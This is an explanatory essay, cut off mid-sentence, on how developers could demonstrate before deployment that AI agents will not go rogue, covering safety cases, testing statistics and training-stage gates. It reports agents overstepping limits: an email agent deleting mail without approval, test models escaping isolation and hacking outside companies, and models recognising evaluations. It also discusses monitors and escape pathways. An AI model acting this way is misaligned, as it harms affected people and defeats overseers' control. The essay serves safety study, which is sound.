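# Showing before deployment that a powerful AI agent will not go rogue

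## What a safety demonstration before deployment is

A safety demonstration before deployment is an argument, backed by evidence that other people can check, that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer, the company that trains the system, presents this argument before anyone uses the system for that purpose. Companies release most software without such a demonstration and fix faults as they appear. Some researchers and officials want developers of powerful AI agents to demonstrate safety first, because some of the harm these agents could do might be irreversible.

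An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps with little human direction, using tools such as code, a web browser or other programs. An agent can send an email itself, while a chatbot only drafts it for the user to send. On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her own email. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting. The same set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the agent apparently lost the instruction to wait when the mail was compressed to fit the model's working memory. It began deleting emails, and Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

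Nobody had hacked the agent, and its behaviour can be explained without malice. An AI system goes rogue when it acts, without authorisation from the people responsible for it, in ways that cause serious harm or escape their ability to correct or stop it. Losing a few emails is far from serious harm, but Yue couldn't correct or stop the agent until she reached her computer, so it met the second part of the definition. Milder overstepping is common. SmarterArticles also reports an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2 per cent of several thousand test runs. That figure is the rate of exceeding instructions in tests and doesn't estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

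Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence that others can check, that a system meets a stated safety claim. Engineers also use the word for the process of establishing that confidence, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the whole process of determining whether a system performs as intended. Assurance is usually presented as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a Ministry of Defence definition that requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes safety cases by their focus on outcomes. A safety case has to explain why the test results and the developer's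 practices show that the risk is acceptable; listing them is not enough. It also covers only the stated setting. Weeks of good behaviour on a test inbox might have supported a case for inboxes of that size, but that case would not have covered Yue's real mailbox.

Deployment can be public or internal. Public release gives customers or the general public access to a model. In internal deployment, the developer uses the model itself, through its staff and within its systems, whether or not a release follows. A demonstration required only at release can therefore come after a good deal of real use. OpenAI has acknowledged this problem in part. The risk assessment in its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models in external deployment and "in some cases" internal ones.

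### Meeting the specification, and having the right one

A specification is a precise description of what a system should do. Verification checks whether the system meets the specification. Validation checks whether the specification, and the system that results from it, is what people need. In NASA's *Product Validation*, part of its systems engineering guidance, verification means objective evidence that the product meets every "shall" statement in the requirements. Validation means showing that the product does its job in the environment where people will use it, preferably with the real users operating it. AI safety researchers adopted the distinction early. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) phrases it as the questions "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?"

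Suppose a developer specifies that a mail agent must not delete any message without the user's approval, and then proves that it never does. The agent passes verification, but it could still forward confidential emails to strangers, or request approval for so many deletions at once that the user clicks yes without reading them, because the specification doesn't forbid either. NASA describes the same problem in its own projects, where a system sometimes completes verification and then fails at a critical phase of validation, causing delay and extensive rework.

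With rogue agents, the problem starts earlier, because nobody has a complete specification of the behaviour to rule out. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2023) said in his submission to the US Senate, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, that "safe" is too general and ill-defined a requirement. He proposed that developers should at least prove that their systems will not do certain obviously unacceptable things, such as copy themselves, break into other computers, divulge classified information or defame real people. He added that a system could meet all these requirements and still be capable of harm. Such a list gives developers something definite to verify, but it does not solve the problem of validation, because the dangerous behaviour may be one that nobody thought to list.

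Failing to find danger in a test is weaker than having evidence of safety, and how much weaker depends on how good the test is at finding danger. Suppose an agent has a one-in-ten chance of being dangerous, and every safe agent passes the test. If the test catches 90 per cent of dangerous agents, a pass lowers the chance of danger to 1 in 91. If it catches 10 per cent of them, a pass that looks identical in the report lowers the chance only to 1 in 11.

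AISI applies this to red teams, the people a developer asks to attack its safeguards. Their failure to break anything counts as evidence only alongside a positive argument that they had the skill and the incentive to succeed. Yue had no such argument for her weeks of testing with the smaller inbox. If the volume of mail made the agent lose her instruction, a smaller inbox was unlikely to expose the fault, however long she watched it.

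Buhl and colleagues describe a default under which reviewers treat a system as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. If nobody has looked for a hazard, that gap counts against the developer, rather than in its favour as it would if others had to show that the system was unsafe.

### From Windscale to the Senate

That default has a long history in British industry. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces it to the 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear site, which led to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959 and a licensing scheme that required a safety case. On 6 July 1988, a disaster on the Piper Alpha offshore oil platform killed 167 people. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) quotes the first of the 106 recommendations from Lord Cullen's inquiry, which was that operators should have to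 submit a safety case for each of their installations. Regulations requiring this came in 1992.

On the railways, the pressure for safety cases came from the King's Cross fire of 1987, the Clapham accident of 1988 and then privatisation, which broke up a single national operator. *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* (1994) barred anyone controlling railway infrastructure from letting trains use it until the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, had accepted a safety case. The main lines have since moved to safety management systems and safety certificates, described in the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2006).

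According to *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), all three industries follow the principle that whoever creates a risk must manage it. The operator writes the safety case because it knows the plant best. An independent regulator challenges the case and can prohibit the activity if the case has serious shortcomings. Wilkinson thought that the process of writing the case did more good than the finished document. For example, while preparing the case for one platform from the 1970s, the operator discovered long runs of pressure relief pipe with no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million on modifications.

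Under *Safety cases*, the current guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, the operator has to address, before a risk exists, how it will control the associated hazard. The operator develops the safety case in stages, typically with one version before construction begins and a fuller one before the plant operates.

Safety cases are widely used, but it is uncertain whether they prevent accidents. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation through safety cases works better than regulation without them. They point out that civil aviation has an extremely low accident rate, although aircraft certification does not require safety cases. Industries adopted the method because it seems plainly better to write the reasoning down than to leave it implicit.

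Some safety cases have been bad. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 service personnel, a review by Charles Haddon-Cave severely criticized the aircraft's safety case. ONR reprints his list of common faults for its inspectors. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which the writers argue that the aircraft is safe when they should be examining what might make it unsafe. In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), ONR announced that it wanted operators to return to practical working documents instead of ones "produced primarily to satisfy regulatory process". AI developers would be adopting a method that has a sensible rationale but very little measurement of how well it works.

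Bengio and Russell applied the principle to AI in statements to a US Senate forum on 6 December 2023. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, compared a potentially dangerous AI system to a new drug, which counts as unsafe until the pharmaceutical company has shown otherwise. Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, argued that companies have a strong incentive to pay for safety research if they must prove safety, but can simply wait if governments have to uncover the problems. Russell also asked that companies bear the burden of proof, and cited nuclear power, aviation and medicines as precedents.

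Bengio wanted the demonstration "prior to full training and deployment", while Russell wanted it before release. These deadlines correspond to nuclear safety cases made before construction and before operation. Before training, there is no finished system to examine, and Bengio granted that the properties of advanced systems are often unknown until someone builds them. He therefore suggested that regulators use the amount of computing power in a training run as a rough proxy for danger. By the time of release, the finished system can be tested, but the company running it has already been exposed to any danger it poses. The choice between the two deadlines depends largely on how much of the risk one thinks arises inside the company before release.

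### Why an agent is unlike a reactor or an aircraft

A reactor's designers choose its parts, calculate how each behaves and combine the calculations. Russell observed that AI research worked in much the same way until deep learning took over. Developers now train a network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers by making quintillions of small adjustments to improve its performance. They can inspect every number, but Russell judged in 2023 that the network's internal workings remained largely impossible to understand. Developers therefore lack a kind of evidence that nuclear safety cases rely on heavily. Engineers can support the claim that fuel rods will contain their fission products with experiments and calculations about the rods, but developers have no identifiable component to examine in the same way to support the claim that an agent will not copy itself to another computer.

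Generality adds to the difficulty. ONR expects a nuclear safety case to cover every intended mode of operation, and a power station has a manageable number of them, but nobody can list every use of a general-purpose agent. Buhl and colleagues expect that AI safety cases will often have to cover widespread, open-ended use by many people, so the developer must argue about tasks that nobody has yet thought of. Tests cover only a sample of those tasks and miss some problems. After a long-running model misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that the company's earlier tests had not captured, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concluded, "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

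Unlike a weld under inspection, an agent may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in real use. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and developers are already trying to reduce it. AI Brief (2026) reports that OpenAI has a method for simulating deployment that, among other benefits, made its models less likely to recognise an evaluation. In the arithmetic above, evaluation awareness lowers the share of dangerous agents that a test catches by an amount the tester does not know.

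### The parties and the order of work

The developer writes the safety case and is responsible for it. An assessor, a person or body outside the developer's chain of command, checks it. Government institutes such as AISI test models and study what an adequate case would need to contain. Regulators decide what developers must show and, where the law allows, refuse permission to deploy. Insurers take on part of the financial loss, so they have their own reasons to ask for evidence.

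The task runs in roughly this order:

1. State the claim: which harms the agent must not cause, in which setting, and how low the risk has to be.
2. Set the gates, meaning the points in development that a system may pass only after the responsible people have accepted a safety demonstration.
3. Build the argument that connects the claim to the evidence, and attack its weak points.
4. Test what the agent can do and what it tends to do.
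5. Prove mathematically whatever admits of proof.
6. Find a way to judge the agent's work where it exceeds the judges' own abilities.
7. Give outsiders enough access to check the case.
8. Satisfy the public rules and technical standards that apply.
9. Insure what can be insured of the risk that remains.

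## How low the risk must be, and how much testing that would take

Nobody can check a promise that an agent "will not go rogue" unless the developer states the harm, the system and its tools, the setting, the period and the probability. For example, the developer might say: "During one year of internal use by at most 2,000 staff, this version of our coding agent, with access to company code but no open internet connection, has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of copying its weights to a computer we do not control." Weights are the trained numbers that make up a model.

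An investigator could determine from records whether such copying had happened. The claim would no longer apply if the company gave the agent an open internet connection, because that would give the agent new ways to do harm. The period matters because risk accumulates. A risk of 1 in 1,000 per year comes to about 3 per cent over thirty years.

The right unit for measuring risk depends on what the system does. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend a rate of failure over time for a system that continuously controls something dangerous. For an emergency shutdown system, which acts only when something else has gone wrong, they recommend a probability of failure on demand. They suggest counting failures of flight controls per flight instead of per hour, because the danger peaks at take-off and landing. By the same reasoning,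 an agent that works all day needs a failure rate per task or per year, while the mechanism for switching it off needs a probability of failure on demand.

### Thresholds already in use

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, calls a risk catastrophic when a developer's model could foreseeably and materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets nearly the same threshold, at more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites another OpenAI definition, for severe harm, with a much higher threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

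These thresholds specify how large the harm must be, but not how unlikely. An agent could also go rogue without reaching them. If it copied itself to a rented server and then did nothing, it would have escaped its developer's control while causing no deaths and little damage. A claim about rogue behaviour should therefore explicitly cover escape.

Older industries do set numerical limits on risk. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for regulating high-risk AI, cites the American requirement to show that a reactor design's expected frequency of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 years. For civil aviation, Littlewood and Strigini quote a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. They consider this reasonable because each aircraft has many critical systems, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 1 in 10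 chance of at least one such failure. They also note that the requirement excludes software faults.

*Affirmative safety* proposes that regulators choose the categories of risk and set a threshold for each, and that developers show they stay below it. (The later section on regulators covers who has the authority to do this.) The paper's illustrative threshold for widespread loss of control is 1 in 100,000, but it gives no time period for that figure, so a developer could not yet test against it.

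### Who has given a number

None of the companies covered by *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* expresses its risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. Almost all of them scored below 10 per cent on defining a tolerance, and Meta scored highest, at 22 per cent. xAI sets a numerical threshold for misuse, at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but has not defined a risk tolerance for loss of control. Another developer explicitly declines to set acceptance criteria for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, because it considers its capability levels for that risk exploratory.

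OpenAI's newer framework commits the company to estimating the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, but its published tiers describe abilities, such as reliably evading detection across a variety of tests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that companies across the industry use capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards, in place of criteria for acceptable risk. A company can therefore know that it must add safeguards without having decided how much residual risk (the risk left after all safeguards) it will accept. The same paper describes a growing reliance on marginal risk, the increase in risk over a baseline. Developers choose different baselines. OpenAI's tier for helping novices make biological or chemical weapons, for instance, uses the tools available in 2021.

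Anthropic reports its conclusions about risk in words rather than numbers. Its report on Claude Opus 4.6 put the risk of sabotage by the model at "very low but not negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers cannot tell from these terms whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

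People have estimated the risk from AI as a whole. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2023 that the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI was about 10 to 25 per cent. Such estimates vary enormously from person to person. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it, because the two groups disagreed strongly about the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. But a developer can't use a forecast about the whole century to decide whether to release a particular agent.

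### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose a developer does adopt a number and tries to confirm it by testing. Let *p* be the chance that any one task ends in the failure, and assume that *p* is the same for every task and that tasks are independent. The chance that one task goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* tasks in a row go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that a clean run leaves plausible, set that chance to 5 per cent:

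(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an agent completes *n* test tasks without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, or 1 in 100 after 300 tasks. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 tasks would be less than 5 per cent. This does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the rate is lower, which would depend on what one believed before the test. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*. If one failure occurs, the 95 per cent bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the developer needs nearly 60 per cent more testing to support the same claim.

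Suppose a service handles 10 million agent tasks a day, or 3.65 billion a year, and society will tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year. The tolerated rate is then 1 catastrophe in 3.65 trillion tasks. The formula requires three times that many clean tasks, or about 11 trillion, which would take 3,000 years at 10 million a day.

The number of years of full-scale operation needed for testing does not depend on the number of daily tasks. A busier service accumulates evidence faster, but each task must also be proportionately safer. The number of years is always 3 divided by the tolerated annual risk, which gives 300,000 years if the 1 in 100,000 in *Affirmative safety* is an annual figure.

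A realistic test programme falls far short of this. A million tasks without a failure would be a lot of testing for agents that work for hours at a time, and it would bound the failure rate at 3 in a million. At 10 million tasks a day, a failure rate at that bound would mean 30 catastrophes a day.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, so testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would cut this to 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

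They then asked whether programmers could reach the target sooner by finding and fixing bugs. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Extending that trend, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

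Littlewood and Strigini explain that software becomes more reliable ever more slowly as it is tested and repaired, because the faults that cause frequent failures are found and fixed early, leaving those that rarely cause any. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a clean record from before the repair is no longer reliable evidence. This is a problem for AI developers because they usually repair a model by training it further, which can change behaviour well beyond the fault they meant to correct.

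Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the corresponding calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 and a half years. Road deaths are common compared with the catastrophes that AI safety claims are about.

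Butler and Finelli found an exception: if a system receives only one input a day, and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to about 1.3 years. An agent doesn't fit this exception well, because its tasks are long and someone must also decide whether each result was acceptable. An agent's off-switch fits better, because operators seldom need it and could rehearse its use many times, provided the rehearsals resemble a real emergency.

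### Independent trials and realistic conditions

The 3/*n* bound requires independent trials. Copies of one model are a poor source of these because they share the same weights and faults, whereas human drivers differ in their habits. If a developer runs 100 scenarios 100 times each, and the agent behaves the same way every time it meets a given scenario, the 10,000 runs contain only 100 independent trials, so the bound is 3 in 100 rather than 3 in 10,000.

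Once agents are in use, shared faults could also make many copies fail at once, rather than over years with time to respond to each failure. For example, a software update or a widely forwarded message could give millions of copies the same unusual input on the same afternoon.

Test conditions must also match the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability can only be stated for a particular environment; the same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another. They knew of no way to measure how demanding an environment is, so nobody could use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another. Summer Yue's test inbox did not match real use. Test and use also differ when an agent recognises tests and behaves differently in them, which a later section covers.

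Someone also has to notice the failures. If checkers catch only one failure in ten, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 30/*n*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi criticizes Anthropic's confidence in its monitoring for this reason. In one evaluation, the company's models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review.

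### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Waiting for failures to show up in testing is impractical, so some researchers try to estimate their frequency from near misses. Because a model's answers vary, a query that has produced only refusals may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures that chance for each query in a test set, then extrapolates from the ten highest values to estimate the highest chance to expect from any query in a much larger set.

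The extrapolation uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs. Each query has some chance of producing a harmful answer, and *Q*(*n*) is the chance that only one query in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that −ln *Q*(*n*) falls as a power of *n*, so each tenfold increase in *n* divides it by the same factor. In an invented example, if −ln *Q*(*n*) is 8 for 100 queries and 4 for 1,000, the chances are 0.03 per cent and 1.8 per cent. If the halving continues, the worst query in 10,000 should produce a harmful answer about 14 per cent of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 37 per cent.

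Their forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time for dangerous chemical and biological information. They also tested behaviour closer to going rogue by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different standing instructions and having it choose between two actions, one of which would gain it power, keep it from being shut down or move its weights elsewhere. The average error in the predicted worst case was 5 percentage points, but it was 14 points when no instruction in the test set had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when forecasts matter most.

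This is a real but limited advance on counting failures. The largest extrapolation in the experiments was a thousandfold, while going from a million test tasks to 3.65 trillion requires one of more than a millionfold. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and they acknowledge that multiple-choice answers might not reflect what a model does on open-ended work.

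*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests two ways to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to find by random sampling. The more successful one, importance sampling, searches for inputs that trigger the output and then corrects for how unlikely those inputs are. The other fits a probability distribution to the model's internal scores and extends it into the tail.

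Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that importance sampling often finds no trigger for the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero. This error is especially dangerous in a safety estimate because it hides a real risk. Their own method breaks one very rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, nine successive steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance, give a probability of 1 in a billion. Their method was often more accurate under a scoring rule that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally. When the rule penalized underestimates heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better, and they suggest that auditors of catastrophic risk may prefer the older method.

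Both pairs of researchers worked with small models and a precisely defined event, which was a particular token (a word or part of a word) being the model's top choice to come next. Nobody has an equally precise definition of going rogue over a task lasting hours. The rarest event that Parulekar and Liu studied had a probability of 1 in a billion, which is still more than 3,000 times as high as the worked example allows.

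Conservative Bayesian methods count evidence other than test runs. A full Bayesian calculation needs a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing starts. If the prior makes every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, *n* clean trials leave only about an even chance that the next *n* will also be clean. With a conservative method, the assessor instead makes one modest claim and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose that evidence about the design makes the assessor 90 per cent sure that the annual risk is far below the tolerated 1 in 1,000. In the worst case, the remaining 10 per cent of the probability lies just above that limit. The odds that the system is acceptable then start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95 per cent confidence. That takes 1,000 × ln(19/9), or about 750, years of clean operation, instead of the 3,000 needed with testing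 alone.

An assessor who was 95 per cent sure at the outset would need no test years, so the strength of the conclusion depends almost entirely on where that initial confidence came from. Reactor engineers get their confidence from calculations about a reactor's components, but developers of trained networks have no such calculations.

### Dividing the risk among pathways

A developer can also set a limit on total risk and divide it among pathways, the chains of events by which a system could cause the harm. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report outlines such a scheme. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report lists eight pathways, including sabotaging safety research, planting backdoors in code for later models and escaping to outside computers. It then breaks the risk into the probability that misalignment occurs, the harm expected if it does, and the share of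 that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The ratings are again in words, such as "low" and "somewhat low", which can't be multiplied together.

If an annual risk budget of 1 in 1,000 is split equally among eight pathways, each is allowed a risk of 1 in 8,000, which would be even harder to confirm by waiting to see whether a failure occurs. But suppose one pathway is escape, which requires the agent to make an attempt, the access controls to fail and the monitors to miss it. If each has a 1 in 20 chance, the product is 1 in 8,000. If the access controls blocked all of 60 staged attempts, that would support the 1 in 20 figure for them, and 60 is a feasible number of tests.

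The multiplication is the weak point because it assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and an agent that can defeat the access controls may also be able to fool the monitors. If the monitors always fail when the access controls do, the true figure is 1 in 400, twenty times the allowed risk. Butler and Finelli criticised the same assumption in aviation, where engineers had hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail independently. They concluded that no feasible experiment could justify it at the levels of reliability required. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend using few interacting components and keeping their interactions simple, so that the analysis stays manageable.

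The risk budget must also cover pathways that nobody has listed. Anthropic rates the risk from these as low, largely because its staff tried to think of other pathways and found none beyond the eight it lists. thezvi objects that ruling out those eight does not rule out the rest, particularly when the developer has prepared for those eight.

### Whether such numbers mean anything

Some engineers think that figures like these deserve no confidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes guidance that left out methods of predicting reliability from development data because their results could not be trusted. The objection is stronger for AI, because one factor in a calculation may be a guess about a model's motives. Multiplying guesses can produce a precise-looking figure that hides disagreement, which would be easier to see if the risk were just called "low". In the discussion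 of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one participant also doubts that estimating many small steps works better than asking experts for the overall risk.

The usual reply is that the decision to release an agent implies a number anyway. Suppose that releasing it would bring $2 billion in benefits over a year, and that the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Anyone who releases it because the benefits outweigh the expected harm is implicitly treating the annual probability of catastrophe as below 1 in 500, and writing that figure down lets others dispute it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, adds a practical argument based on the expectation in British safety engineering that operators make risks as low as reasonably practicable. He accepts that measurement is not always practical, but argues that where it is, a company that only follows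 a standard may miss chances to reduce the risk.

The reply is a valid point about decisions, but it isn't evidence about the agent. The 1 in 500 is what the decision-maker has to believe, and it would be the same if the agent were far more dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini defend very strict numerical targets as meaningful, but they also conclude that nobody can show that complex software meets them. A developer could make the same distinction by publishing its target beside the risk limit its tests support. In the worked example, the target is 1 in 3.65 trillion per task, while a million tasks without a failure support a limit of 3 in a million. Other evidence, or judgement, has to cover the remaining factor of about 11 million.

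## When the demonstration is due: before training, before internal use or before release

A developer can require the demonstration before training a system, before its own staff use it, or before releasing it to the public. Waiting brings better evidence, but by then some of the harm that an earlier demonstration might have prevented could already have happened.

### What each gate can still prevent

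Before training, the developer has to forecast the system's abilities and behaviour from earlier models, smaller training runs and the planned amount of computing power. It can also inspect what already exists, such as the security of the training computers and the tasks the system will practise on. Requiring the demonstration at this point can prevent harm at every later stage, including during training.

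Agents could cause harm during training because they are already acting on real computers. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, often by running code or using other tools, and an automatic grader rewards good results. But delaying training leaves expensive hardware idle and postpones every later stage. If a developer cancels training because a forecast of the model's risk was too pessimistic, it also gives up a system that would have been safe, and may never find out.

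Before internal use, the developer has a working model and the records of its training, and can test both the model and the safeguards around it. Requiring the demonstration at this point can still prevent harm that depends on the access staff would give the model, for instance to the company's code or its safety research. A delay deprives researchers of their best tool. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that people now use AI systems to speed up AI research. Withholding a model from a company's researchers may therefore also delay its successor.

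If the demonstration is due before release, the developer can include records of staff use as evidence. After its long-running model misbehaved in staff use, OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. Requiring the demonstration at this stage can still prevent harms that need a large number of users, such as misuse by strangers or many copies failing on the same day, but it can't undo an escape that happened during the staff trial. Delaying release costs the company sales and keeps a useful product from customers.

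The value of the better evidence depends on when the risk arises. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 per cent of the total risk arises during training, 30 per cent during internal use and 40 per cent after release. A release gate that stops 90 per cent of dangerous systems removes 36 per cent of the total risk. A gate before training that stops only 40 per cent of them removes 40 per cent, because it acts before any of the risk arises. If 80 per cent of the risk arises after release, the release gate removes 72 per cent, while the training gate still removes 40 per cent.

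A developer can also use all three gates. If the internal-use gate stops 70 per cent of dangerous systems, and each gate works as well on systems the earlier gates missed as on any others, together they remove about 76 per cent of the risk in the first example. Three-quarters of the remaining risk arises during training, where only the least reliable gate applies, so the developer has reason to keep checking while training goes on.

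For years, company policies have mentioned checks at more than one stage. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of three developers' policies, found that the policies typically scheduled tests during training as well as before and after deployment, and set conditions for halting development. But the stricter requirements tended to apply late. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needed safeguards before deployment, and only the more extreme "Critical" level required them during development too.

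### Tests that reached real systems and people

In the summer of 2026, several organisations found that models under test had acted against real outsiders. In the best-known case, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced some safeguards to measure the full risk. The models got past the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to target it.

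OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had used that estimate to decide where monitoring was necessary. A training gate depends on the same sort of forecast, but it has to be made before the model exists, whereas OpenAI underestimated a model it had already built.

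OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, in response, the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could resume. Separately, it found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model not yet released, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to deploy and put its largest planned run on hold while smaller runs produced more evidence about behaviour.

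OpenAI also tightened the isolation of its research computers. It had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, but then required it for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as one named Sol. Monitoring a model adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run it. The company said the security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

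On 16 September, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed six new safety incidents and had a new internal process for reporting safety problems. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

Meta and Google confirmed similar cases, reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own, which the section on testing covers.

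Government tests have also gone wrong. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a hacking test in which the institute gave agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs tests and test environments. By 1 October it could resume most of its work.

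These cases are weak evidence about how often an agent would go rogue in an office, because many of the agents were doing hacking exercises, some with reduced safeguards. They are much stronger evidence about when a demonstration is due. Requiring one only before release would have prevented none of the harm, which occurred while people were collecting the kind of evidence that such a requirement calls for. Testing a model for a dangerous ability is itself risky, so a developer needs some demonstration that the test environment is safe before the test begins.

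AISI drew a similar conclusion about development as a whole. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, says that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially as risks now emerge during development. AISI wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, but says it does not seek to impose requirements. This gives developers technical advice but does not create an outside body that could refuse them permission to train.

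### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026, during its second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for demonstrating safety at the training stage. The guidelines say developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. OpenAI treats a full safety case as a long-term aim. It doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

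By the time reinforcement learning starts, the developer already has a model that reviewers can test, usually one trained to predict text. If reviewers review the run again before each continuation, they have to forecast only the next stretch of training, which is much easier than forecasting a complete system from a plan.

According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, the technical argument has three parts:

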